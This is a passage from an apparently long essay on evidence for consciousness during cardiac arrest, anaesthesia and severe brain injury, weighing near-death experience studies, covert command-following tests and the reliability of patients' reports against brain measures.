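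The first comparable human recording came from an 87-year-old man with a brain injury and seizures whose heart stopped during EEG monitoring. In *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain*, Vicente and colleagues (2022) found a surge of gamma activity after the other activity in both hemispheres had faded. News of the recording led to speculation that he had seen his life pass before him. Greyson, van Lommel and Fenwick (2023) replied that gamma activity fell after the heart stopped, and only its share of the total rose. For example, if gamma power drops from 10 units to 6 while total power drops from 100 to 30, gamma's share doubles from 10% to 20%.

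In *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (2023), Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, again led by Borjigin, studied four comatose patients as doctors withdrew their ventilators. In two of them, gamma activity surged as oxygen ran out, and connections between the hemispheres strengthened. The surge included the area where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, which some neuroscientists consider the minimum needed for conscious perception. The other two patients showed no surge.

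All four patients died, so nobody could ask them what they had experienced, and researchers cannot tell from the recordings whether such surges are more common in people who are having an experience. Researchers also cannot assume that coherent gamma activity means the same thing in a dying brain as in a waking one. The rats that woke up under sevoflurane had low coherence in their fast rhythms, so high coherence is evidently not necessary for being awake, and it may not be sufficient for consciousness either.

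The human surges also came before the patients' circulation had stopped completely. They are evidence that a brain short of oxygen can briefly be very active, which makes an experience at that point more plausible, but they provide no evidence of activity, let alone experience, after the EEG has gone flat.

### Why a memory cannot date itself

A survivor who remembers a tunnel of light cannot tell from the memory when the experience took place. It may have happened as blood pressure fell in the seconds before the arrest, during the arrest itself, or while the brain was slowly recovering afterwards. Martial and her co-authors made this objection to AWARE II. The same problem arises with surgical patients' dreams.

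Recovery offers far more time for an experience than the arrest does. If a patient's heart is stopped for 20 minutes and the patient takes a day to become fully alert, the arrest makes up just over 1% of that time. An experience isn't equally likely at every moment, and the approach of death might trigger one. But Martial and colleagues cite recordings from inside rodent neurons, by Schramm and his team, that showed no surge of fast activity during resuscitation. They suggested that near-death experiences were more likely to occur during the slow recovery afterwards.

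The content of the experience does not settle the matter either. People who wake in hospital and learn that their heart stopped have a reason to interpret a strange dream as a near-death experience, and they may also remember it as happening when they nearly died. In earlier work, Martial's team found that coma survivors with near-death experiences were more prone to false recollections than other coma survivors, and worse at telling whether a memory came from the outside world or from their own minds.

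Researchers can date an experience only if it includes something that happened at a known time. For this reason, AWARE II played three unusual words through headphones only during the arrest. If a patient had correctly remembered them, the patient must have taken them in at that time. A memory of a surgeon's remark or a nurse's face can also be dated if staff noted the time and nobody could have mentioned it to the patient later. Even then, only that part of the memory is dated, because a patient might hear a real voice during compressions and dream of a tunnel the next morning.

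### The argument for experience without brain activity

The case that some people had experiences while their brains were inactive relies on timing. Van Lommel and Greyson (2023), in *Critique of Recent Report of Electrical Activity in the Dying Human Brain*, set it out in reply to Xu's study. It runs roughly as follows:

1. After the heart stops, the EEG soon goes flat and stays flat until a defibrillator restores the heartbeat.
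2. In animals, sounds no longer produce measurable activity even in the brain stem.
3. An arrest in a coronary care unit always lasts longer than 20 seconds, usually at least one to two minutes, and one elsewhere lasts longer.
4. So all 562 survivors in four prospective studies must have had a flat EEG for a time.
5. Some of these people had vivid, clear experiences during the arrest.
6. Those experiences therefore did not depend on a working brain.

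Greyson also thinks the evidence may challenge the assumption that consciousness is purely a product of the brain. He and Pehlivanova examine this assumption in their chapter *Near-Death Experiences* (2025). Some who share his view suggest that the brain transmits consciousness instead of producing it.

The fifth step is the weakest. The survivors certainly reported experiences, but the argument depends on those experiences having occurred while the EEG was flat, and nobody recorded both. An experience a few seconds before the EEG went flat, or an hour after it recovered, would fit all the other steps.

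Step 1 is also too simple, because AWARE II suggests that chest compressions can restore some electrical activity in the brain before the heart restarts. Greyson and van Lommel doubt those recordings, and they may be right. If so, nobody knows whether the EEG was flat in the other studies either, since researchers inferred that from how long the arrest lasted.

A flat EEG also does not prove that the whole brain is inactive. Scalp electrodes mainly detect activity shared by many neurons in the cortex and miss deeper activity, as ALIUS's *Near-death experience in the public debate* explains. ALIUS makes this point about Pamela Reynolds, a surgical patient whose near-death experience people often say happened without brain activity, and concludes that the EEG data from her operation do not rule out a physiological explanation. But most theories of consciousness give the cortex a central role,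 so on those theories deep brain activity alone would not explain a rich visual experience. The timing is a more serious problem for the argument than the limits of the EEG.

Memory creates a further difficulty. The survivors could describe their experiences later only because their brains had stored them or otherwise acquired a record of them. If the brain was entirely inactive during the experience, it could not have stored anything at the time, so someone who accepts step 6 has to explain how the memory got into the brain afterwards. This is not impossible, but it requires a second unknown process.

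Van Lommel also argued that if lack of oxygen caused near-death experiences, all of his patients should have had one, yet only 18% reported one. The Skeptic's *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of the Dying Brain* rejects this argument, with good reason. Patients differ in how long they go without oxygen and how well compressions work. They also differ in what they remember, so some of the other 82% may have had an experience and forgotten it. And the same cause can affect people differently, just as some volunteers report a dream after a given dose of propofol while others report nothing.

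### The NEPTUNE model

Martial and colleagues proposed the most detailed physiological account so far, which they call NEPTUNE. It starts with falling oxygen, rising carbon dioxide and increasing acidity in the brain. Neurons become more excitable, especially in areas that deal with vision, memory and the sense of one's own body, and release a flood of transmitters. The model then links particular transmitters to particular parts of the experience:

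| Feature | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Peace and calm | Serotonin acting on 5-HT1A receptors, endorphins and GABA |
| Vivid visions | Serotonin acting on 5-HT2A receptors, and dopamine |
| A sense that it is more real than life | Dopamine |
| Detachment from oneself | Possibly glutamate |
| A lasting memory | Noradrenaline, acetylcholine and glutamate |

Some proposed explanations of near-death experiences have experimental support. In rats deprived of oxygen, serotonin in the brain rose to 100 to 200 times its normal level, and dopamine rose more than sevenfold within a minute. Psychedelic drugs that act on serotonin 5-HT2A receptors, such as DMT, produce experiences that closely resemble near-death ones. Electrical stimulation of the junction between the temporal and parietal lobes can make people feel that they have left their body or that someone else is present. People who have had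 near-death experiences are more prone to REM intrusion, in which features of dreaming sleep appear while a person is awake.

But the evidence for NEPTUNE comes from different species and situations, and no one has observed the whole sequence in a single person. Martial and her co-authors call the model theoretical and say they do not know which of the processes are necessary. They also left out theories on which the mind can separate from the body, partly because neuroscientists take it as a basic principle that experience arises from the brain. The model therefore describes how a brain could produce a near-death experience, but does not independently test whether it does.

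In a long critique, summarised in UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say*, Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova argue that hallucinations caused by brain disorders usually involve one sense and soon fade, whereas near-death experiences involve several and stay with people for decades. This is a fair point about many hallucinations, but it fits ketamine poorly, since the volunteers in Sarasso's study had long, vivid dreams.

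Their objection about brain stimulation is better. People whose temporoparietal junction is stimulated may feel disembodied, but they still see the room normally and do not believe they can move around outside their body. Martial and colleagues concede that no study has fully reproduced the experience, and suggest that stimulating one small spot cannot reproduce the effects of a surge of neurotransmitters on the whole brain. Greyson and Pehlivanova add that stimulation has never let anyone accurately perceive something hidden from view. NEPTUNE would have to explain such perception if it occurred, but nobody identified the image in AWARE II, and Martial and colleagues say that no sufficiently rigorous study has confirmed such perception.

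Parnia's group criticised the model on other grounds. It objected to comparisons with drug experiences and suggested that severe lack of blood might activate dormant pathways in the brain. In *Reply to 'Recalled experiences of death'*, Martial's team answered that there is no evidence for such pathways in people or animals. The team also rejected Parnia's term "recalled experience of death", because death is by definition irreversible and these patients recovered.

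Most survivors recall nothing, and the NEPTUNE model makes this harder to explain as forgetting. If the chemistry of an arrest strengthens memory, as NEPTUNE proposes, people who had an experience should usually recall it, and those who recall nothing probably had none. But the model's account of memory is among its most speculative parts. It is based largely on what transmitters such as noradrenaline do in brains with a normal energy supply. During an arrest, a brain may release plenty of noradrenaline and still have too little energy to form a lasting memory.

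### Attempts to record the experience as it happens

Fainting offers a safer way to study the same question. In a 2024 experiment by Martial's group, healthy volunteers fainted in a laboratory while researchers recorded their EEG. Those who afterwards described something like a near-death experience had more slow delta and theta activity than the other volunteers, and their brain activity was more complex. Those with richer experiences had more of this slow activity around the temporoparietal junction. Fainting is brief, so the researchers could time each experience far more precisely than in a cardiac arrest. The results also show why slow waves can't be taken as a sign that experience has stopped. But a faint is much milder than an arrest, and the brain's blood supply returns by itself within seconds.

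In 2026, Nautilus' *The New Science of the Near-Death Experience* reported that Martial had recently completed the first EEG recordings of patients during near-death experiences. Such recordings could provide an EEG and a report from the same person, which AWARE II lacked. Recordings alone would not solve the timing problem, because patients could describe the experience only after waking, and researchers would still have to decide which part of the recording it belonged to.

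Researchers can also study operations in which surgeons cool a patient's body and stop the circulation on purpose, as the feasibility study *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* set out to do. The researchers know exactly when the blood stops flowing and can have their equipment ready. However, the patients are under general anaesthesia, so if they recall nothing, the drugs may be the reason.

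Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues (2026) make a bold claim in *Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death*. At 13 hospitals in Britain and Spain, they played sounds to patients, starting two minutes after the heart had stopped. For some patients, a quantum computer helped to choose the sounds using *entanglement*, a link between particles that makes their measured properties match in ways classical physics cannot explain. Survivors later heard ten sounds and tried to pick out the five that had been played. Müller (2026), in *Experimente liefern Hinweise für Wahrnehmung während des klinischen Todes*, reports scores for the 142 survivors analysed. The 46 whose sounds were chosen without entanglement averaged 4.94 out of 10, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The two groups whose sounds were chosen with entanglement averaged 6 and 6.68.

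Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the other 96 people were split evenly, a group of 48 guessers would average between about 4.5 and 5.5 in 95 of 100 experiments. But a sound from a loudspeaker is the same vibration in the air however a computer chose it, and the patients who heard ordinarily chosen sounds remembered none of them, which makes it more likely that something else differed between the groups. For example, one of the entangled groups heard newly composed melodies, and if those resembled one another, patients could have picked them out without having heard them before. An independent team would need to repeat the result with identical sounds in every group.

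Even a successful repeat would be far from establishing the title's claim. The patients were being resuscitated, so their brains probably had some blood flow. A patient can also choose the right sound from a list through implicit memory, without having experienced the sound. Müller notes that the researchers accept that they tested memory after resuscitation, not perception during the arrest.

### What the blank in most survivors shows

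Seventeen of the 28 people interviewed in AWARE II, and 82% of van Lommel's patients, reported no such experience. How strongly this suggests that they had none depends on *r*, the chance that someone who had an experience would recall it. Nobody has measured *r* for cardiac arrest, but there are several reasons to expect it to be low. The hippocampus, which forms new memories, is one of the parts of the brain most easily damaged by a lack of oxygen. Doctors often sedate patients for a day or more after resuscitation, sometimes with midazolam, and propofol may also weaken memories from shortly before the dose. Interviews usually have to wait until patients are well enough, and patients may forget an experience in the meantime.

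The gap in a survivor's memory also covers periods when experience was more likely and periods when it was less likely. During a few minutes with a flat EEG and no compressions, the physiology gives strong grounds for thinking that *p*, the probability of an experience, is very small. Suppose *p* is 1% and *r*, the chance that a survivor would later recall an experience, is 0.2. If the survivor recalls nothing, *p* falls only to 0.8%. During long and effective compressions, *p* might be as high as 30%, and would fall to about 26%. These figures are only illustrative, but in both cases the estimate depends almost entirely on the state of the brain.

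Patients who recover well enough to be interviewed are also unusual, because they probably had shorter arrests or better blood flow than those who died. Both would tend to raise *r*, and better blood flow during compressions might raise *p* as well. Their rate of near-death experiences may therefore be higher than the rate among everyone whose heart stops. It could also be lower, if the surges that Xu's team saw in two dying patients produce experiences that only people very close to death have. In AWARE II, 514 of the 567 patients died and could not be interviewed.

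## Recovery after anaesthesia and brain injury

People who recover from an anaesthetic or a brain injury can say what the unresponsive period was like, which most of the patients in AWARE II never had the chance to do. Researchers can also test people as they recover, and these tests show that the abilities to obey a command, reason and remember do not all return together. People can't take such tests as an anaesthetic takes effect, when they lose responses, memory and perhaps experience, all within minutes.

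### Reasoning before memory

Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, anaesthetised 30 healthy volunteers for three hours without operating on them. They started with propofol and then gave isoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic, at a concentration high enough for surgery. Another 30 volunteers stayed awake, reading or watching television. This second group showed how much of any improvement in test scores came from practice alone.

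After the isoflurane stopped, the volunteers heard a recorded command every 30 seconds to squeeze their left or right hand twice. Once volunteers had obeyed two sets of commands in a row, the team gave them six tests and repeated these every half hour for three hours. In one test, they memorised ten three-dimensional figures and then picked them out from a set of 20. In another, they sorted objects by an unexplained abstract rule. The other four covered reaction time, working memory, clicking on shrinking squares, and matching symbols to digits.

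At first the volunteers did worse than before on every test. On five of the six, their speed fell by more than five standard deviations, a very large drop. Abstract reasoning was among the first abilities to return. The team had expected it to return last, because it depends on the prefrontal cortex and earlier work suggested that the brain recovers from back to front.

The rest of the order is less certain. The paper gives two sets of estimates. The probability that accuracy in reasoning recovered more than half an hour before accuracy in remembering the figures is 72% in one set and 98% in the other. But the two sets conflict about sustained attention, which recovers early in one and hardly at all in the other. The text also reports a small remaining deficit in memory for the figures after three hours, while the table of results shows no reliable deficit. The volunteers could probably reason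 accurately before they could remember accurately, but the study doesn't establish the full order of recovery.

The team also measured the complexity of the EEG, which fell under anaesthesia and had returned to its waking level by the last two minutes before the volunteers responded. The volunteers may already have been having experiences that they could not yet show, or complexity may recover before experience does, as it may have done in the rats that stayed still under sevoflurane. The paper contains no reports of what the volunteers experienced in those two minutes, so it is unclear which happened.

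As Mashour and colleagues point out, the early return of reasoning fits global workspace theory, which gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. But the tests measured what people could do with information, which they distinguish from experience. A volunteer could have been conscious for some time before being able to squeeze a hand on request, let alone work out a sorting rule.

### Several routes to waking

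Surgical patients do not all wake in the same way. Chander, García and colleagues (2014), in *Electroencephalographic Variation during End Maintenance and Emergence from Surgical Anesthesia*, recorded the EEG of 100 patients after routine orthopaedic operations, from the moment the anaesthetist turned off the gas until the patient responded to a voice. At the start, 95 of them had strong slow rhythms of the kind that also appear in deep sleep. They then took different routes:

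| Route to waking | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Slow rhythms faded abruptly, then the patient woke some time later | 23% |
| Slow rhythms faded gradually before the patient woke | 20% |
| Slow rhythms were weak for nearly the whole period | 16% |
| Slow rhythms stayed strong until the patient woke | 31% |
| Unclear | 10% |

These categories are partly a convenience, because the patients' recordings varied continuously and the researchers chose a threshold to divide them. The route a patient took was linked to age, but showed no clear link with sex, type of gas or length of operation. Patients whose slow rhythms faded before they woke were 43 on average, while those who woke straight from slow rhythms were 58.

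The route to waking may still affect what patients report. According to Chander and colleagues, patients who report a dream are more likely to have had weak slow rhythms just before waking, a period which they compare to REM sleep. If they are right, the 31% who woke straight from slow rhythms had less opportunity to dream before waking. Two patients who experienced the same thing during surgery, or nothing, could then give different reports because one woke more gradually.

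Among patients who spent more than ten minutes without strong slow rhythms before waking, 90% had minimal pain afterwards, compared with 44% of those who spent less than a minute in that state. The researchers suggest that waking abruptly may be worse for patients, but severe pain could equally have caused the abrupt waking.

### Reports from the waking period

Like the patients given remimazolam, someone who has just woken may talk sensibly but form few lasting memories. They might describe a dream to a nurse and by evening have forgotten both the dream and the nurse. The memory gap that patients report the next day can include time when they were awake and talking, so its length does not reliably show how long they were unconscious.

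Weak memory can also lead patients to misjudge when they had an experience. They may remember a voice, a sore throat or the feeling of a tube coming out, but not the recovery room where it happened. If their next clear memory is of the ward, they might naturally assume that the fragment came from the operation. The Brice interview can catch such mistakes only if patients know which memories came after they woke.

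Patients report more dreams when interviewed immediately than when interviewed later, but their attention and memory are also at their worst then. To address this, Cecconi and colleagues build consistency checks into an immediate interview. They ask whether the volunteer heard any tones, and later whether there were one or two different tones. A volunteer who answers "no" and then "two" has given at least one unreliable answer. However, a confused volunteer can also give consistent but wrong answers, which these checks would not detect.

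It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Mashour's memory test used figures that the volunteers first saw after waking, so it shows that memory is weak at that point but does not measure mistakes about the preceding hours. Schreier, Fecchio and colleagues (2025), in *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, designed a pilot trial to combine several of the missing measurements. They planned to sedate 12 volunteers twice, track their responses to a beep every five seconds, test their thinking as they recovered, ask what they had experienced, and measure PCI in half of them. A trial this small could show whether the method works, but not how often reports are wrong.

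### Following an instruction without moving

Recovery from a severe brain injury can take months, and nobody can be sure when experience returned. A patient who first obeys a command in the tenth month may have been conscious since the third month. *Unexpected emergence from the vegetative state* (van Erp, Aben and colleagues, 2019) describes such cases as "delayed discovery rather than late recovery of consciousness".

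Adrian Owen and colleagues found a way to look for consciousness earlier. In 2006 they tested a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a traffic accident. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a 2024 review, puts the test five months after the injury. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to show where the brain is active. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her home. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the walk activated areas involved in navigation. The researchers could not distinguish her results from those of healthy volunteers.

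Responding to an instruction with brain activity but no visible movement is called *covert command-following* or *cognitive motor dissociation*. Scientific American's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate* reports that some critics doubted the woman was following instructions and suggested that the words had activated those areas automatically. It also reports that the Paris neuroscientist Lionel Naccache urged caution. *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026) describes a control experiment that counts against the critics' suggestion. Healthy people who heard the same key words without being told to imagine anything did not show the same activity.

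A later experiment makes an automatic reaction still less likely. *Some People Who Appear to Be in a Coma* (Claassen and Edlow, 2022) describes how Martin Monti and colleagues told patients to think about tennis if the answer to a question was yes, and about walking if it was no. One patient answered reliably, which required understanding each question, knowing the answer and choosing between two kinds of imagery. Hearing the word "tennis" does not explain that choice.

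Imagining a game of tennis on request is much better evidence of consciousness than the neurons that tracked a podcast under propofol. Those neurons reacted to whatever the researchers played, whereas the patient has to start imagining when asked and keep going. The objection that the brain does all this without experience is no stronger here than it was against the hand squeezes under anaesthesia.

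### How many patients pass, and how many fail

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres. The investigators included Owen and the earlier sceptic Naccache. Examiners assessed each patient with a standard bedside scale. Within seven days, the patient had an fMRI scan, an EEG or both while being asked to follow instructions. Depending on the centre, the task was to imagine playing tennis, imagine opening and closing a hand, try to open and close it, or tell certain sights or sounds apart.

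Patients counted as cases of covert command-following if they neither obeyed commands nor spoke intelligibly at the bedside but had a positive result on at least one task in the scanner or during the EEG. Automated analysis classified the results, with thresholds strict enough to keep chance positives rare.

| Condition at the bedside | Patients | Passed a brain test |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
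| Minimally conscious, but not obeying commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Both groups together | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visibly obeying commands or speaking | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Of the 241 patients, 101 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among those who had shown none, the figure was 20%, not 25%. But people often quote the 25% as if it were the share of seemingly unconscious patients who are secretly aware. For example, Hawkins (2026) applies "up to one in four" to patients in the vegetative state in *Can she hear me?*.

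Even the 20% figure may not hold for other groups of patients. The patients were not a random sample, and those tested long after their injury had survived and reached a specialist centre. The share with covert command-following ranged from 2% to 45% across the six centres. Patients who had both kinds of test had more chances to pass, and 46% of them passed at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only fMRI and 13% of those who had only EEG.

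Chance is unlikely to explain most of the passes. If every scan and every EEG had a 5% risk of a false positive, about 16 of the 241 patients would have passed by luck, far fewer than the 60 who did. The number would be higher if each session gave patients several separate chances to pass. The fMRI and EEG results agreed hardly better than chance, which is harder to explain, because a patient who can follow instructions ought to be more likely than others to pass both tests. Bodien's team suggests that patients' awareness may fluctuate between sessions, or that the two methods may detect different things.

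Of the 112 visibly responsive patients, 69 (62%) failed the brain tests, although they could obey a command or speak at the bedside and so were conscious by any ordinary standard. Bodien and colleagues point out that the tests require minutes of sustained effort, far more than squeezing a hand once, and that strict thresholds miss weak responses. Some healthy volunteers also failed, with pass rates between 70% and 100% in the centres' own trials. *Brain Activity Characteristics of Patients With Disorders of Consciousness* (Duszyk-Bogorodzka, Zieleniewska and Jankowiak-Siuda, 2022) adds that patients may be unable to follow instructions because their attention wanders, they have lost language, or they cannot see or hear properly.

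Survivors of cardiac arrest did particularly badly, with only one of the 12 visibly responsive patients passing a brain test. Twelve patients are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that doctors should infer very little from a failed test after a cardiac arrest.

### What recovered patients remember

Patients who pass such a test and later recover could, in principle, describe what it was like. Claassen and Edlow report that the patients researchers have interviewed did not remember being covertly conscious, but do not say how many were interviewed.

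Maria Mazurkevich was 30 when a blood vessel ruptured in her brain. She did not move when Claassen asked her to open her eyes or wiggle her toes. His team then recorded her EEG while telling her to keep opening and closing her right hand, and then to stop. Her hand stayed still, but her brain activity differed between the two commands. About a week later she slowly began to respond, and within a year she had recovered without major limitations. She remembers nothing of her time in intensive care when she appeared to be comatose.

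In *Border Line*, Owen (2017) reports the opposite result for a man he calls Stephen. At 19 Stephen choked and went without oxygen for 10 to 15 minutes, and two months later doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state. Owen's team tested him for four days with fMRI, EEG and other methods and found no sign of awareness. Months later he laughed at a remark of his mother's, and he gradually regained speech and movement. When he returned to the laboratory, he described the electrodes and the scanner. The team showed him photographs of staff and rooms, and he correctly distinguished those he had encountered during the tests from those he had not. He said he had felt trapped but not in pain, and had constantly tried to communicate.

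Stephen's case is the best of these because the researchers could check his memories against events whose timing they knew. Owen doesn't say how many photographs there were, so it is hard to calculate how well Stephen could have done by guessing. His family could have told him about the scanner, though they are less likely to have taught him to recognise the staff. Implicit memory might also have made the faces familiar, but it would not explain his detailed description of the tests.

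The table sets these two beside some other patients who later gave an account.

| Patient | Condition as others saw it | Brain test | Later account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Mazurkevich | Comatose | Passed | Remembers nothing |
| Stephen | Vegetative state | Failed | Remembers the tests, staff and rooms |
| A woman in a 2011 study | Minimally conscious | Failed | Says she understood the task and tried to do it |
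| A man whom Michael Young interviewed | Unaware | None described | Remembers events and conversations vividly |
| Zack Dunlap | Brain-dead | None described | Says he heard a doctor tell his parents |

The woman was one of three people who failed the fMRI task in a study by Bardin and colleagues, which Hawkins describes. Young, a neurologist in Boston, told McDonough that the man he interviewed still finds the memories traumatic. Young accepted that the case might be an outlier. Dunlap's case appears in a 2025 paper, *Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing*. He recalled being angry that he could not show he was aware. The evidence is his own account, and someone could have told him about the conversation afterwards.

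Others have made similar claims. *Proceedings of the Second Curing Coma Campaign NIH Symposium* mentions the novelist Saul Bellow, who gave a long account of a time when the people around him thought he was in a coma. *General anaesthesia in end-of-life care* notes that some patients with severe head injuries who were diagnosed as being in a deep coma have recalled events in critical care. Unless these memories include details that others can check, they may come from a dream or from the confused days of recovery.

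This evidence is very thin. Most of it is single cases, several of them from magazines, and writers are far more likely to cover a patient with vivid memories than one with none. Nobody in the table both passed a test and remembered the period. We can't estimate *r*, the chance that a covertly conscious patient will later recall an experience, because nobody has published how many recovered patients neurologists have asked what they remember.

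A single case can still refute a general rule. If following an instruction shows that a patient is conscious, Mazurkevich was conscious during a period she no longer remembers. If Stephen's memories are genuine, a person can be conscious through four days of testing and fail every test.

### Why failing means less than passing

The reasoning about odds that applied to the hippocampal recordings applies to these tests too. Let *s* be the chance that a conscious patient passes, and *f* the chance that a patient with no experience passes. Then

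passing multiplies the odds by s / f

failing multiplies the odds by (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Results from Bodien's visibly responsive patients suggest that *s*, the probability that a conscious patient passes the test, is about 0.38. Suppose that *f*, the probability that an unconscious patient passes, is 0.05, and that before the test a patient has a 30% chance of being conscious. Passing multiplies the odds of consciousness by 7.6 and raises the chance to about 77%. Failing multiplies the odds by 0.65 and lowers the chance only to about 22%. If *s* were instead one in 12, the rate for cardiac arrest survivors, failing would lower the chance only to 29%.

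The asymmetry comes from the low value of *s*. If 95% of conscious patients passed, failing would be strong evidence against consciousness, lowering its chance from 30% to about 2%. Later recall works the same way, with *r* in place of *s*.

The true *s* for patients who do not respond may be lower than 0.38. Bodien's responsive patients had shown that they could obey commands or speak, but a patient may be in pain, or aware of a familiar voice, without understanding speech. Such a patient is conscious but would almost certainly fail the test. The value of *f* is also a guess, because researchers have no independent way to identify patients who certainly have no experience.

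Patients who pass these tests also seem more likely to recover. McDonough cites a 2019 study of intensive care patients in which 41% of those who showed covert command-following could look after themselves a year later, compared with 10% of those who did not. But patients with less brain damage may be more likely both to pass and to recover, so this adds only a little evidence that those who passed were having experiences at the time.

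Families often have to decide about life support before any of this is clear. Claassen and Edlow say families typically decide within 10 to 14 days of the injury. Hawkins argues that doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious and consider pain relief for all of them, whatever the scan shows, although the drugs may make a patient less alert and hinder rehabilitation. A failed test is a poor reason to withhold pain relief or, by itself, to conclude that a patient is unaware.

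These decisions also limit what researchers can learn. According to McDonough, about 70% of deaths in intensive care after traumatic brain injury follow the withdrawal of life support, often within three days. Stephen and the woman in Bardin's study could show that their test results were wrong because they recovered. A patient who was conscious, failed the same test and then died would count as a correct negative.

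## Whether reports are a weaker basis than third-party evidence

Stephen failed four days of brain tests but later described the scanner, while Maria Mazurkevich passed a brain test but remembers nothing. Most people would trust his memory more than his test results, and her test result more than her lack of memory. Third-party evidence can still seem stronger as a general rule, because anyone can inspect a recording but only one person can inspect an experience.

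The best argument for this rule is that several steps separate an experience from a report of it. To report a pain, a patient has to attend to it, remember it until someone asks, recognise it as pain, find words for it and be willing to say them. An EEG recorded during the operation requires none of these steps. Each step can fail without the patient knowing. For example, someone who has forgotten hearing a voice doesn't notice a gap in their memory. If each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, and failures were independent, only 59% of experiences would reach the interviewer intact.

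### Stockings, faces and jam

Psychologists have shown that people can be confidently wrong about their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed such evidence and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

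In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about a quarter of the switches at most. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. According to the British Psychological Society's digest of the study, these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as explanations of real choices. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants had missed the switches, not that they were too polite to mention them.

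The effect, called choice blindness, also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These results should worry anyone who interviews patients after surgery, because interviewers normally rely on detail and confidence to tell a real memory from an invented one.

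### Wrong about causes, or wrong about experience

The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but nobody showed that they were wrong about preferring it, or about how it looked and felt. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. That seems right. A patient who says "I woke up because the anaesthetist forgot to check the gas" may be wrong about the gas, but this is no reason to doubt that the patient woke up.

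Nisbett and Wilson's review also covers people who were unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them. If those people had no experience of the stimulus, they were right to say so.

Choice blindness is more relevant to anaesthesia because it involves memory. A participant holding the wrong photograph presumably sees it clearly but misremembers which face they picked a few seconds earlier. If people can forget their own choice within seconds while awake, a sedated person can surely forget a dream.

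In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel attacked reports of present experience more directly. He argued that people make large mistakes about what they are experiencing now, even when they are calm and have time to reflect. For example, many people believe they see a wide stretch of the scene before them clearly at any moment. You can test this with a playing card you haven't looked at. If you hold it out to one side, keep your eyes fixed straight ahead and slowly move the card inwards, it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before you can tell what it is. The area of sharp vision is only a degree or two across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length.

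Readers can try this demonstration for themselves, but it doesn't give a rate of error. It shows that people misjudge how clear their visual experience is, but nobody who tries it concludes that they had no visual experience. Schwitzgebel accepts that some aspects of vision are "so obvious it would be difficult to go wrong about them", as McKilliam (2025) notes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*. Severe pain is probably as obvious as anything in vision, at least while it lasts.

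McKilliam also discusses Anton syndrome, in which damage to the visual cortex leaves people with profound visual deficits that they deny having. They describe surroundings they can't see. Everyone accepts the third-party evidence in this case, and the patients are certainly wrong about their surroundings. It is less clear that they are wrong about having a visual experience, because they might be mistaking vivid mental images for sight.

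### How much someone needs before saying yes

Two people can have the same faint experience and give different reports of it, because one of them has a stricter standard for what counts. McKilliam's example is that one person's "brief glimpse" may be another's "no experience". Psychologists separate a person's standard from their sensitivity with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

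Suppose a screen sometimes shows a faint flash. *H* is the share of flashes after which a person says "seen", and *F* is the share of blank screens after which they say it. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A volunteer who says "seen" after 77% of flashes and 23% of blank screens has a *d′* of about 1.5, and so does one who says it after 31% of flashes and 2% of blank screens. Both are equally good at telling a flash from a blank screen, but the second reports seeing fewer than half as many flashes.

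Michel (2023) says in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that people who are unsure tend to say they saw nothing. A volunteer who wakes from sedation with a faint impression must similarly decide whether to report it. Researchers cannot correct for any bias in that decision by calculating *d′*, because they cannot give someone a dream on some trials and not on others.

A strict standard also distorts the brain evidence. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025) warns of this problem in studies that sort brain recordings by whether people said "seen" or "unseen". In a sedation study, recordings made during a strict volunteer's faint dreams would be labelled "no experience", and researchers would look for signs of unconsciousness in the brain of someone who was dreaming.

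Researchers also can't solve the problem by ignoring reports and relying on performance. People with blindsight score well above chance on tests involving objects they say they can't see. Some researchers conclude that vision can be unconscious, and others that these people have a faint visual experience they don't acknowledge, but the scores fit both views.

### Brain measures began with reports

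Researchers had to learn which EEG traces go with experience, largely by asking people, as they did when they set the cut-off for PCI. So it is hard to see how a brain measure could be more trustworthy than the reports behind it. McKilliam calls this the "primacy worry".

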